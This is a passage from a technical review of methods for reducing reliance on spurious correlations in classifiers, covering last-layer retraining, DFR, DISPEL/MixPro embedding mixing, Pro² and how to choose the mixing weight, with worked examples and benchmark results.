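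### Group balance and the "free lunch"

In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues claimed that developers could improve worst-group accuracy without new data or group labels. They trained a network on 95% of the training data, then retrained its last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes in both steps. Compared with ERM on all the training data, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments, but it didn't improve on Waterbirds and fell from 67.4% to 64.4% on MultiNLI. They called the method a "free lunch" and left open why it worked even though both parts of the data were equally unbalanced between groups.

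In December 2025, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that training squeezes each class's embeddings together around the majority examples, while held-out data keep their natural variation and so lead to a better boundary. They found no sign of this collapse within the usual training time or after three times as long.

The second explanation was group balance. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples within each class from 0.05 to 1, separately for the ERM training set and the held-out set. They kept the classes balanced and the amount of data in each stage constant. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ERM models on the examples held out for last-layer retraining.

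Last-layer retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set had a higher ratio than the ERM training set, and it did worse when the ratio was lower. With standard group proportions and no class balancing, it was worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it on all four datasets. A Swin Transformer, a different kind of image network, gave matching results on Waterbirds and CelebA.

For each held-out ratio, Hill and colleagues also report the correlation between the worst-group accuracies of ERM and last-layer retraining across only five training ratios. These correlations were at least 0.90 on Waterbirds and 0.99 on CivilComments, but one was only 0.35 on CelebA. The high correlations mean that the balance of the original training data still affects the result after the last layer has been replaced, so they add little evidence that a better-balanced held-out set causes the gain.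 The direct comparisons of accuracy are stronger evidence for that claim.

The 2025 results mainly change the explanation for the 2023 gains. On CelebA and CivilComments, the 2023 ERM models were trained on classes balanced by repeated sampling, which can severely damage worst-group accuracy over a long training run. Retraining the last layer repaired this damage. On CelebA, it brought an ERM model trained with a poor balancing method back to about the level of the best ERM model, whose classes were balanced by discarding examples. The strong Waterbirds result in the table came from a validation set with far better group balance than the training data. Holding out data and retraining the last layer is therefore not a remedy by itself, although a few combinations of balancing methods on CelebA and CivilComments beat every ERM model by more than one standard deviation.

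Hill and colleagues conclude that DFR probably sets an upper limit for last-layer methods that have no group labels. MultiNLI may be an exception. One version of SELF, which selects examples that an early copy of the model gets wrong, reached 73.3% there, compared with 70.8% for DFR in the same experiments. Equal groups are not the best choice on that dataset, where worst-group accuracy fell in the 2025 experiments as the groups approached equal size.

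## Mixing each example of the large set with a balanced one

DFR overfits when the balanced set is very small, while ordinary training on the large set makes the model rely on the background again. DISPEL (Xue et al., 2023) combines the two datasets to avoid both problems. It averages the embedding of each large-set example with that of a balanced-set example and trains a new last layer on these averages.

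### The algorithm

The version described here needs class labels for the large set, and the balanced set must contain every combination of class and attribute value. The developer chooses two numbers between 0 and 1, the mixing probability $\alpha$ and the mixing weight $s$. Each example in the large set, with embedding $z$ and class $y$, has a chance $\alpha$ of being mixed. To mix it, the developer picks a random balanced-set example of the same class, with embedding $z'$, and replaces $z$ with

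$$\tilde z = (1-s)\,z + s\,z'$$

The other examples keep their original embeddings. The class label is $y$ in either case, because both parts of a mix have the same class. The last step is to fit a new last layer to the whole modified dataset by ordinary training. (The paper's prose once calls $s$ the mixing probability, but that is $\alpha$.)

As an example, take embeddings with only three entries. The bird entry is about 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, the background entry is 1 for water and −1 for land, and the brightness entry has nothing to do with either. Suppose the large-set example is a waterbird on water, $z = (0.9,\ 1.0,\ -0.3)$, its partner is a waterbird on land, $z' = (1.1,\ -1.0,\ 0.7)$, and $s = 0.4$. The mix is

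$$0.6\,(0.9,\ 1.0,\ -0.3) + 0.4\,(1.1,\ -1.0,\ 0.7) = (0.98,\ 0.20,\ 0.10)$$

The bird entry still clearly indicates a waterbird, but the background entry has shrunk by more than half. If the partner had also been on water, the background entry would have stayed at 1.0. In each class, half of the possible partners are on water and half are on land, so the result depends on the average over many mixes.

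In the Waterbirds training data, 95% of waterbirds are on water, so their average background entry is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. In the balanced set, the average is 0. Mixing changes the average in the large set to

$$(1-\alpha s)\times 0.9$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $s = 0.4$, this is 0.54, and for landbirds the average goes from −0.9 to −0.54. The average bird entries stay about 1 and −1. The background therefore predicts the class less well than before, while the bird predicts it equally well.

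Mixing also reduces the overfitting seen in DFR. With ten images per group in the balanced set, the two class means of a useless entry such as brightness typically differ by about 0.32 standard deviations by chance. Mixing multiplies this difference by $\alpha s$, which reduces it to 0.13 in the example. The large set adds very little chance difference if it has thousands of distinct images.

At $s = 0$ or $\alpha = 0$, the method is ordinary last-layer retraining on the large set. If both are 1, the method replaces each large-set example with a balanced-set example of the same class. This amounts to DFR, except that the classes keep their large-set proportions.

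### Differences from mixup and from pooling

Mixup, a general training method from 2017, also averages pairs of examples. It draws both from the same training data, usually without regard to class, and picks a new random weight $\lambda$ for each pair from a beta distribution. It then averages the labels along with the inputs:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

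With $\lambda = 0.7$, averaging a landbird image with a waterbird image gives an example labelled 70% landbird and 30% waterbird. Training on these averages helps a model on new data of the same kind as its training data, but it does not weaken a spurious correlation. Most of the waterbirds in the averages are on water, so the background is still correlated with the class.

DISPEL weakens the correlation because one member of each pair comes from the balanced set. It also keeps $s$ fixed. Xue and colleagues point out that mixup's usual distribution averages 0.5, which would weight the two datasets equally whether or not equal weights are appropriate.

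Pooling, which adds the balanced set to the large set, has almost no effect when the balanced set is small. Adding ten waterbirds on each background to the Waterbirds training data raises the share of waterbirds that are on land from 5.0% to 5.8%. Repeating the 40 balanced images until they make up half of the data would train the last layer on each image about 120 times, so it could memorise incidental details. DISPEL with $s = 1$ and $\alpha$ below 1 has the same problem, because each "mix" is then a copy of a balanced image. At lower values of $s$, each copy is blended with a different large-set image.

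An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues suggests that repeating examples from small groups can greatly reduce worst-group accuracy. They retrained the last layer on the CelebA validation set and sampled the four groups equally often, so the 182 blond men appeared as often as the 8,535 non-blond women. Worst-group accuracy was 67.7%, compared with 88.3% for DFR, which discards the surplus from the larger groups. On Waterbirds, where group sizes are less unequal, the figures were 89.2% and 92.9%. The training procedures also differed in other ways, but DFR without its $\ell_1$ penalty still reached 86.0% on CelebA.

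Pooling data from two sources can create a spurious correlation. *When More is Less* (2023) describes this problem in medical data from different hospitals. If a disease is more common at one hospital, a model trained on data from both can predict the disease from signs of which hospital the data came from. Balancing the disease rates across hospitals often, but not always, improved worst-group performance. If the balanced set comes from a new source, DISPEL should be less prone to this problem because it mixes the same share of that source into every class.

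### Results on the 2023 benchmarks

The table shows DISPEL's worst-group accuracy (%) and its gain in percentage points over DFR with a balanced set of the same size. As in the earlier DFR results, the balanced set has either 10 examples per group (20 on CivilComments) or the most that half of the validation data allows.

| Dataset | Small balanced set | Gain over DFR | Largest balanced set | Gain over DFR |
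|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.4 | 7.6 | 92.8 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 86.6 | 14.6 | 88.5 | 1.2 |
| CivilComments | 70.0 | 1.5 | 71.0 | 0.9 |

With 40 balanced images from CelebA, DISPEL was almost as accurate as DFR with about 364. On Waterbirds, DISPEL with 40 images came within 2.4 points of DFR with about 264. The method is therefore most useful when group labels are very scarce, which fits the explanation that it prevents overfitting.

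The gains with the largest balanced sets are too small to show much. Among the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set, 1.2 points is about two images. *ExMap* (2024) reports that the smallest Waterbirds test groups have 642 images each, so one point there is about six images. The 1.5-point gain with the small set on CivilComments is also smaller than the 3.0-point spread between DFR runs.

On CivilComments, the balanced set probably has little left to correct, since balancing the classes already gives most of the improvement. On CelebA, DISPEL's 86.6% is well above the 73.7% that LaBonte and colleagues got from balancing classes alone, so the 40 group-labelled images evidently made a large difference.

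### How large the large set really was

In these experiments, both datasets came from the same half of the validation data. That half has thousands of examples for CelebA and CivilComments, but only about 600 images for Waterbirds. The Waterbirds validation set also lacks the spurious correlation, so Xue and colleagues used the group labels to resample it into a set of 2,000 images with the correlation restored.

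| Group | Distinct images available (about) | Images in the large set, with repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 233 | 948 |
| Landbird on water | 233 | 52 |
| Waterbird on land | 66 | 43 |
| Waterbird on water | 66 | 957 |

The 2,000 images include at most about 395 different images: 233 landbirds on land, 52 landbirds on water, 43 waterbirds on land and 66 waterbirds on water. Each image of a waterbird on water appears 14 or 15 times on average. The largest balanced set has about 264 different images, so the "large" set has only about one and a half times as many.

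The overlap between the two sets is also a problem. The largest balanced set uses nearly all the waterbirds in that half of the data, so the large set could add new landbirds but hardly any new waterbirds. When the balanced set has ten images per group, the large set could add a few dozen waterbirds on each background. The 7.6-point gain on Waterbirds is evidence that mixing reduces overfitting, but it is little evidence of how the method would do with thousands of new images, where it might well do better.

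Using group labels to build the large set did not give DISPEL an unfair advantage, since restoring the correlation makes the task harder. But a developer who had group labels for all 600 images could run DFR on the largest balanced set and get 91.8%, which is more than DISPEL gets with ten images per group. CelebA is a much better test of the intended use, because its validation set is nearly as skewed as its training set and needs no resampling.

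In their work on last-layer retraining, Hill and colleagues avoided the problem by setting aside 20% of the Waterbirds training data. That gives about 959 different images with the original correlation, though only about 11 of them would be waterbirds on land. It also leaves fewer images for the network's initial training.

### When only training data are available

A developer with no held-out data has to take both sets from the network's training data. Xue and colleagues also tested this case and found that a larger balanced set did not always improve worst-group accuracy.

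A likely reason is a mismatch between the embeddings of old and new minority examples, which is how Kirichenko and colleagues explained DFR's worse results when it used training data. A larger balanced set reduces random noise but not this mismatch. Labelling more of the original training data may therefore be a poor use of the budget, and a few new examples could help more.

### From DISPEL to MixPro

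Xue, Payani and colleagues (2024) later replaced the DISPEL paper, under the same preprint record, with *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings*, which was published at the machine learning conference ICML. The method is now called MixPro, for "mix and probe" (a linear probe is a linear classifier trained on fixed embeddings).

MixPro mixes every large-set example, so it drops $\alpha$ and keeps only $s$. It uses the same formula and always mixes an example with a partner of the same class. Its aim is broader, because the small dataset doesn't have to be balanced and can be a sample from any target distribution, such as X-rays from a new hospital or drawings instead of photographs. The large set is the source data, for which the developer already has a model or embeddings.

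The experiments changed along with the aim. CelebA and CivilComments are gone, and so is mixing across classes. Of the three benchmarks in the table above, only Waterbirds remains. The new datasets are:

- UrbanCars and bFFHQ, a set of faces labelled young or old, where most of the young faces are women and most of the old ones men;
- Camelyon17, with tissue images from different hospitals;
- PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, where the source and target differ in image style, photo collection or location.

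The 2023 paper also included experiments that fine-tuned the whole network. MixPro keeps the network fixed, and Xue and colleagues warn that updating it makes overfitting to the few target examples more likely. They compared MixPro with a method that mixes both images and embeddings and also updates the network. On PACS, with sketches as the target, MixPro's mean average precision was 84.50, compared with 81.97 for the other method. On Office-Home, the figures were 90.84 and 85.05. These results are consistent with the warning, but the methods differ in too many ways to conclude that keeping the network fixed caused the gains.

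Another method adjusts only the network's normalisation layers, which rescale values between other layers. On PACS, MixPro beat it by 75.4% to 72.5% with one sketch per class, but by only 79.5% to 79.4% with ten. DISPEL's lead over DFR also nearly disappeared with more labelled examples.

### Pro², a way to shrink the embedding first

The closest competitor to MixPro is Pro², introduced in *Project and Probe* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023). It also uses a large source set to avoid overfitting a small target set, but does so by reducing the number of weights learned from the small set.

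The "project" step looks for a few useful directions in the embedding space. Using the source data, it finds the direction $\Pi_1$ that best predicts the class, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on up to $d$ directions:

$$\Pi_i = \arg\min_{\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[\ell(\Pi^\top z,\ y)\big] \quad \text{subject to } \Pi \perp \Pi_1,\dots,\Pi_{i-1}$$

Each embedding then becomes a list of $d$ numbers, one for each direction. The "probe" step trains a linear classifier on these numbers, using only the target examples. With $d = 16$, the classifier has 16 inputs instead of the 2,048 in a full ResNet-50 embedding, so it has far fewer ways to fit noise.

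Chen and colleagues show that the extra error on the target has a bound with two terms. The first comes from having only $M$ target examples and grows with $\sqrt{d/M}$, so reducing $d$ from 2,048 to 16 makes it about 11 times smaller. The second measures how much of the best target classifier lies outside the chosen directions. It shrinks as $d$ grows, but more slowly when the source and target differ a lot.

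Experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA followed this pattern. A single direction worked best when the target data had the usual spurious correlation, but more directions and more labels were necessary when the target data contained only minority groups. Pro² beat ordinary last-layer retraining by 5 to 15% in accuracy when target data were scarce. On Living17, which tests whether a classifier recognises new kinds of animals in familiar categories, Pro² reached 91.2% with one image per class, compared with 87.1% for DFR. With five images per class, Pro² reached 99.2% and DFR 98.8%. Pro² also needs little compute. With saved embeddings, nearly 30,000 training runs took less than a day on four ordinary processors.

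Xue and colleagues object that Pro² chooses its directions before seeing any target data, so it can discard one that matters only in the target. They prove this for a simple case with three directions. In the source, $v_1$ or $v_2$ indicates the class, and $v_3$ is noise. In the target, $v_2$ or $v_3$ indicates the class, and $v_1$ is noise. Pro² learns $v_1 + v_2$ from the source and discards $v_3$, so it fails on the half of the target examples where only $v_3$ indicates the class. MixPro trains on embeddings that contain all three directions and learns to use them.

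The proof is less convincing because it allows every direction after $\Pi_1$ to shrink to zero, while Chen and colleagues describe their directions as orthonormal, which requires each to have length 1. Under that rule, the second direction in the example would be $v_3$, because it adds the least noise, and Pro² with $d = 2$ would keep the necessary information. The general worry is still reasonable for real embeddings, where thousands of directions look useless in the source data and a small $d$ leaves most of them out. It matters less on Waterbirds, where the bird's shape predicts the class in the source data too.

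### MixPro with 2 to 16 examples per class

Xue and colleagues compared MixPro with DFR, Pro², mixup on the target embeddings, and a method that combines 96 classifiers trained on the source data to differ from one another. They used 2, 4, 8 or 16 target examples per class and repeated each experiment five times. They took one set of embeddings from a ResNet-50 they trained on the source data, and the other from a larger model, a vision transformer, that they left unchanged.

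MixPro had the best overall results with both. Averaged over the datasets, it beat the baselines by 4.3% with two examples per class and 3.9% with four, and its largest lead was 7%. Some baselines matched it on individual datasets but did badly on others. DFR and mixup were furthest behind with two examples per class. The mixup baseline used only the target examples, so the comparison is stronger evidence for adding source data than for using a fixed weight.

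These numbers are not comparable with the 2023 results because they measure accuracy over the whole target distribution, not in the worst group. For Waterbirds, UrbanCars and bFFHQ, the main results average two kinds of target, one with equal groups and one with only minority groups. In the minority-only target for Waterbirds, every waterbird is on land and every landbird is on water, so a classifier could get a perfect score by using the background alone and reversing the usual rule. High accuracy on such targets shows that the model adapted to the new data, but not that it stopped relying on the background. The results on balanced targets are more relevant to debiasing, and MixPro came first on those as well.

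Very small target sets are also unlikely to be balanced. If a developer draws two waterbirds and two landbirds at random from a Waterbirds target set with equal groups, both birds of a given class have the same background half the time, so the chance of getting one example of each group is one in four. A developer who already has group labels can instead choose one example from each group, which would probably improve on these results with the same number of training examples.

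In the main experiments, Xue and colleagues tuned every method on a large validation set from the target distribution, which a developer with only four labelled images would not have. When they tuned the methods on the few target examples alone, MixPro still outperformed the others on five datasets.

### Storing only the class means

MixPro needs the source embeddings at the time of adaptation, and a developer may no longer have them. Xue and colleagues therefore tested a variant, MixPro-CM, that stores only the average source embedding $\mu_y$ of each class. It mixes each target example with the average for its class:

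$$\tilde z = (1-s)\,\mu_y + s\,z'$$

For Waterbirds with a ResNet-50, this means keeping two vectors, or 4,096 numbers, instead of about 9.8 million for the whole training set. The variant was slightly less accurate than full MixPro but beat all the other methods in the experiments with the vision transformer.

The variant trains on only as many examples as the target set contains, so it can't benefit from the variety of the source images. But its mixed data has the same class averages as full MixPro's, apart from chance. The variant's result may therefore mean that most of the gain over DFR comes from pulling the noisy class averages of the small target set towards the well-measured averages of the large source set. The source averages include the spurious correlation, so the weight $s$ matters just as much for the variant as for the full method.

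The variant also makes it practical to share a model without its training data. A company could publish a network with one average embedding per class, and a user with a few labelled examples could adapt it without the original images.

### Mixing with inferred minority examples

The results for DISPEL and MixPro come from the researchers who developed them. The closest later work, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025), tests a different form of the same idea, mixing text embeddings without any group labels for training. Its method, InterpoLL, first trains a small language model, which tends to learn the easiest shortcuts. It then treats the examples this model misclassifies as minority examples and all others as majority examples.

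InterpoLL mixes each majority example with a random minority example of the same class, which gets a random weight between 0 and 0.5. It leaves minority examples unmixed. If the small model has identified the minority examples correctly, every partner contradicts the shortcut, whereas in DISPEL half of the partners have the usual attribute. In the Waterbirds illustration, the background entry of a waterbird on water would fall from 1 to 0.5 on average, even though the partner's average weight is only 0.25. DISPEL would need $s = 0.5$ for the same effect. InterpoLL also trains the whole language model, not just its last layer.

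On CivilComments, InterpoLL reached 73.9% accuracy on the minority group, compared with 63.5% for ERM, 69.8% for DFR and 69.5% for GroupDRO. Its average accuracy of 84.7% was close to ERM's 85.2%. On a MultiNLI test set designed so that the usual shortcuts fail, it scored 75.6%, compared with 62.4% for ERM and 72.3% for DFR. The method also helped several kinds of larger models. With T5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, average accuracy on five difficult test sets rose from 70.8% to 77.3%.

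These results support mixing within classes to weaken shortcuts, and they suggest that freezing the network is not always best when there is plenty of training data. Korakakis and colleagues did not include DISPEL among their baselines, so the results do not show whether InterpoLL would beat it. InterpoLL relies on the small model's mistakes being minority examples, but on CivilComments many of those mistakes may be comments with wrong labels. DISPEL avoids this risk because a person has checked the group of every partner.

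## How to choose the mixing weight

If the mixing weight $s$ is too low, the classifier keeps relying on the background, and if it is too high, the classifier overfits the few balanced examples. Xue and colleagues analysed this trade-off in a linear model simple enough to give the best $s$ exactly. Their analysis shows what the best $s$ depends on, but it defines "best" as minimising squared loss, and that value can be far from the one that maximises accuracy.

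### A linear model of the trade-off

In the model, the class $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and an embedding has three parts. The core coordinate is $y$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_1$. The spurious coordinate equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Because it has no noise, it is easier to learn than the core coordinate. The many remaining coordinates contain only noise, with total variance $\sigma_\xi^2$. The probability $p$ is above one half in the large set and equal to one half in the balanced set.

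The developer mixes every large-set example ($\alpha = 1$) and fits a linear classifier by ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(w^\top \tilde z_i - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Xue and colleagues solve this in the limit where the large set has far more examples than the embedding has coordinates and the balanced set has far fewer. The number $m$ of balanced examples and the noise variance $\sigma_\xi^2$ grow together, keeping $r = \sigma_\xi^2/m$ constant. A high $r$ means noisy embeddings or few balanced examples.

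Let $c = 2p-1$, which is the average spurious coordinate of class 1 in the large set (0.9 when $p = 0.95$). After some simplification, the solution depends on four quantities:

$$q = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + s^2 r}$$

$$\psi_1 = \lambda + q + \sigma_1^2\big[(1-s)^2 + q s^2\big]$$

$$\psi_2 = q\,(1-s)\,c$$

$$\psi_3 = \lambda + (1-s)^2\big[1-(1-q)c^2\big] + q s^2$$

The classifier can memorise the noise in each balanced example to fit the mixes made from that example. The quantity $q$ is the share of the average error on those mixes that remains after memorising. It is 1 at $s = 0$, where the balanced set has no effect, and falls as $s$ or $r$ rises. The other three quantities describe the variation in the mixed data that memorised noise does not account for. $\psi_1$ measures how much the core coordinate varies, $\psi_3$ how much the spurious coordinate varies, and $\psi_2$ how much they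 vary together. The penalty $\lambda$ adds to $\psi_1$ and $\psi_3$.

The weights on the core and spurious coordinates are

$$w_1 = \frac{q}{\psi_1\psi_3-\psi_2^2}\,\big[\psi_3 - (1-s)c\,\psi_2\big]$$

$$w_2 = \frac{q}{\psi_1\psi_3-\psi_2^2}\,\big[(1-s)c\,\psi_1 - \psi_2\big]$$

The factor $(1-s)c$ is the average spurious coordinate of class 1 after mixing. In each bracket, the first term is what the coordinate would get if it were used alone, and the second subtracts what the other coordinate already explains. At $s = 1$ the spurious coordinate no longer predicts the class, so $w_2$ is zero. The factor $q$ in front shrinks both weights, because once the classifier has memorised the noise, there is little error left for the useful coordinates to remove.

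In a minority example, the spurious coordinate points the wrong way, so the average squared loss on the minority groups is

$$(w_1 - w_2 - 1)^2 + \sigma_1^2 w_1^2$$

(The theorem printed in the 2023 paper leaves out the factor $q/(\psi_1\psi_3-\psi_2^2)$ in the second term, but the derivation in the appendix includes it.)

When $\sigma_1 = 0.5$, $r = 4$, $\lambda = 0.25$ and $p = 0.95$ (the strength of the correlation in Waterbirds), the minority loss is 1.06 at $s = 0$, 0.66 at $s = 0.5$, 0.64 at $s = 0.7$ and 0.68 at $s = 1$. The best $s$ is about 0.7, but the loss changes little between 0.5 and 1.

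The best $s$ is much smaller when the spurious correlation is weaker. With $p = 0.7$, it is only about 0.06, and the loss there is 0.328, hardly better than the 0.332 at $s = 0$. At $s = 1$ the loss is 0.68, as before, because the large set then has no influence.

Noise has a similar effect. With $p = 0.95$ again, the best $s$ is about 0.9 for $r = 1$, 0.7 for $r = 4$ and 0.4 for $r = 16$. Raising $r$ from 4 to 16 has the same effect as cutting the number of balanced examples to a quarter.

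The best $s$ also depends on which test examples the loss covers. The 2024 version of the theorem gives the loss over a balanced test set instead of the minority groups alone. With the original values ($r = 4$, $p = 0.95$), this change lowers the best $s$ from about 0.7 to about 0.35, because relying somewhat on the spurious coordinate helps the majority groups.

### Squared loss and accuracy disagree

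A classifier needs only the right sign to be correct. Squared loss also penalises it for predicting 0.2 when the target is 1. The same weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ give the accuracy on minority examples, which is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1-w_2}{\sigma_1 w_1}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula does not appear in the paper but follows directly from the model. The table applies it to the example with $p = 0.95$.

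| $s$ | Core weight $w_1$ | Spurious weight $w_2$ | Minority squared loss | Same, after best rescaling | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 88% |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 94% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 98% |

Accuracy rises all the way to $s = 1$, where the classifier uses only the balanced set. The squared loss starts to rise near $s = 1$, even though accuracy is still improving, because the core weight has become so small. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any classification, and if we choose the multiplier that minimises the minority loss at each $s$, the loss also falls all the way to $s = 1$.

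With $p = 0.7$, squared loss and minority accuracy lead to almost opposite choices of $s$. Squared loss is lowest at $s = 0.06$, where the balanced set has almost no influence and minority accuracy is 95%. At $s = 1$, squared loss is twice as high, but minority accuracy is 98%.

Overfitting does so little harm to accuracy here because Xue and colleagues chose a limit that spreads the noise over very many coordinates. The noise in a new example is then almost unrelated to the noise the classifier has memorised, so memorising shrinks the useful weights without disturbing predictions on new data. If this were true of real embeddings, DFR would never lose accuracy from having too few balanced examples, but it clearly did on Waterbirds and CelebA.

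In a realistic case with 40 balanced examples, 2,048 coordinates and $r = 4$, the missing noise has a variance of about 0.08 per coordinate instead of zero. By a rough calculation, the resulting overfitting lowers minority accuracy from 98% to 90% at $s = 1$ and from 94% to 87% at $s = 0.7$. Accuracy is still higher at $s = 1$, so restoring the noise does not by itself explain why mixing helps.

A different limit makes accuracy depend on the number of examples. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study last-layer retraining when the number of coordinates $d$ is a fixed fraction $\delta$ of the number of examples. Their model has two classes and no spurious attribute. With equal classes and squared loss, the accuracy is

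$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{k^2\sqrt{1-\delta}}{\sqrt{\delta+k^2}}\right)$$

where $k$ is the distance of each class mean from the midpoint, in standard deviations of the noise. For $k = 2$, which matches $\sigma_1 = 0.5$ above, accuracy is 98% with unlimited data, 91% with two examples per coordinate and 79% with 1.25 examples per coordinate. The formula needs more examples than coordinates, so it does not cover 40 images with 2,048 coordinates. It does show that a classifier trained on too little data can lose a lot of accuracy even when the data are perfectly balanced, and a large second dataset could help with that.

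Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods*, also found that mixing has an advantage when samples are small. They compared three ways of using data with a group label for every example: discarding the surplus from larger groups, giving small groups more weight, and mixing examples of the same class that have different attribute values. They proved that all three reach the same worst-group error with unlimited data if the embeddings are normally distributed and some symmetry assumptions hold. In simulations with very few examples, discarding did worse than the other two, probably because it uses less of the data.

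Xue and colleagues proved that an intermediate $s$ is best for squared loss in their model. The evidence that it is also best for accuracy is experimental.

### Measured effects of the mixing weight

The experiments support an intermediate $s$ when the balanced set is small, because DISPEL with ten images per group clearly beat DFR (in effect $s = 1$) on Waterbirds and CelebA. With the largest balanced sets, DISPEL did only slightly better, so setting $s$ close to 1 evidently does little harm there.

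For MixPro, Xue and colleagues measured test accuracy at different values of $s$ and different numbers of target examples, using ResNet-50 embeddings of three datasets. The best $s$ was lower when there were fewer target examples, as in the linear model. Their target sets were not always group-balanced, so the best values may not carry over to worst-group accuracy. A high $s$ should help more there, because it moves the mixed data closer to the group balance that Hill and colleagues found so important.

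Another calculation in the MixPro paper gives an idea of how quickly noise becomes a problem. When the noise is large, the bound on the test error contains a term proportional to

$$\frac{s^2\sigma^2}{\sqrt m}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $m$ is again the number of target examples. Halving $s$ reduces this term as much as collecting 16 times as many examples. The rest of the bound also changes with $s$, though, so a smaller $s$ does not always reduce the total.

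A similar choice arises when a developer has a little real data and a lot of substitute data, for example from a related source. *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (2024) analyses how much weight to give errors on the substitute data, and recommends comparing a grid of weights on validation data.

### Tuning with few group labels

Most researchers tune on a large validation set with group labels. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which introduced a method that trains a second model with more weight on the first one's mistakes, reports that tuning for worst-group accuracy was critical for every method it compared. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to a weaker penalty on large weights and longer training, and gave much lower worst-group accuracy on CelebA. But a developer with thousands of group-labelled validation examples could use them for DFR instead.

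Xue and colleagues call such a validation set hypothetical and tested two-fold cross-validation instead. They split the few target examples in half, trained on each half in turn, measured accuracy on the other, and chose the settings with the best result. They used two folds because their smallest target sets had only two examples per class, which left one per class in each half. On five datasets (UrbanCars, bFFHQ, VLCS, Terra Incognita and Office-Home), accuracy was in most cases less than 10% lower than with tuning on a large validation set.

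That is a good result for so few labels, but the loss still matters. MixPro's average lead over the other methods was about 4%, and poor tuning can easily erase it.

Cross-validation's main weakness is that it has too few examples to separate the candidates. Xue and colleagues searched 45 combinations of five values of $s$ (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), three learning rates and three penalty strengths. Four held-out predictions can give only five different accuracies, so many of the 45 will tie. With ten examples per group, worst-group accuracy changes in steps of 10 points, and average accuracy over the balanced set changes in steps of 2.5 points.

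For this reason, worst-group accuracy may not be the best criterion for tuning on a small balanced set, even though it is the goal. Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Shaky Prepend*, found that tuning on the worst group's loss is unstable with little validation data, and that the overall loss is often more reliable. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that on image datasets with many groups, choosing settings by average accuracy on the three worst groups gave better worst-group test accuracy than choosing by the worst group alone. In one case, even ordinary accuracy was a slightly better criterion than worst-group accuracy.

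These results do not contradict *Just Train Twice*, because the majority groups do not dominate the average on a balanced set. A classifier that relies on the background will do badly on half of the groups and get a low score.

Comparing losses instead of accuracies would give fewer ties, but it would bring back the problem from the linear model, where squared loss favoured a lower $s$ because the weights had shrunk. A developer who compares losses should first rescale each classifier's scores by a constant chosen on the training half.

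Cross-validation is also biased towards a low $s$. Each fit uses only half of the balanced examples, which doubles $r$ in the linear model. In the worked example, this lowers the best $s$ for squared loss from about 0.7 to 0.56. The final classifier trains on all the balanced examples, so it can use a somewhat higher $s$ than the one cross-validation selects.

One alternative is to use all the group-labelled examples both for training and for choosing settings. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) did this when retraining the last layer with GroupDRO on only 5% of the validation labels, which left seven examples in the smallest group. It chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on the training examples, and used a strong penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. Performance remained good, but this approach is unsuitable for choosing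 $s$. A classifier trained at $s = 1$ can memorise all the balanced examples, so choosing $s$ by training accuracy would nearly always give the highest value.

The penalty needs tuning together with $s$, because both control how much noise the classifier memorises. In the linear model, $q$ depends only on $s^2 r/\lambda$, so doubling $s$ has the same effect on $q$ as dividing the penalty by four. Class weights can matter too, since mixing keeps the class proportions of the large set. The usual weight for the rarer class is the ratio of the class sizes, which is 4 if that class makes up 20% of the data. Stromberg and colleagues show that this is too low when data are limited. With five examples per coordinate, their formula gives a weight of 7.

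### Steps for setting $s$ and $\alpha$

The mixing probability $\alpha$ matters less than $s$. The average spurious signal in each class depends only on the product $\alpha s$, so $\alpha = 0.5$ with $s = 0.8$ gives the same average as $\alpha = 1$ with $s = 0.4$. The two choices differ in other ways, but a few dozen labels are unlikely to be enough to tell which is better. MixPro did well while mixing every example, so a developer can reasonably leave $\alpha$ at 1 and tune only $s$.

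With a small balanced set, the procedure could be as follows:

1. Save the embeddings of both datasets and set $\alpha = 1$. Start with the grid of five values for $s$ and add $s = 1$, so that the comparison includes a classifier trained on balanced examples alone.
2. Split the balanced set into two halves with the same number from each group. This needs at least two examples per group. With only one per group, a half could contain nothing but waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and the classifier would learn the background again.
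3. For each combination of $s$ and penalty strength, mix the large set with one half only and train the last layer. A held-out example must never serve as a mixing partner, because the classifier would then have seen it.
4. Measure accuracy on the original, unmixed embeddings of the other half, then swap the halves. Average over all groups, and check that no single group does much worse than the rest.
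5. Repeat with about ten different splits and average the results. Each fit involves only a linear layer, so this is cheap. It makes the choice less dependent on one lucky split, although it can't replace additional labelled examples.
6. If several values of $s$ score about equally well, choose one of the higher ones, since cross-validation tends to favour values that are too low. Then mix the large set with the whole balanced set and train the final layer.

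If a developer later labels more examples, the best $s$ will probably be higher, so the search is worth repeating. If $s = 1$ scores as well as any other value, the large set no longer improves the score, and DFR is the simpler choice.

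## Mixing across classes when a group is missing
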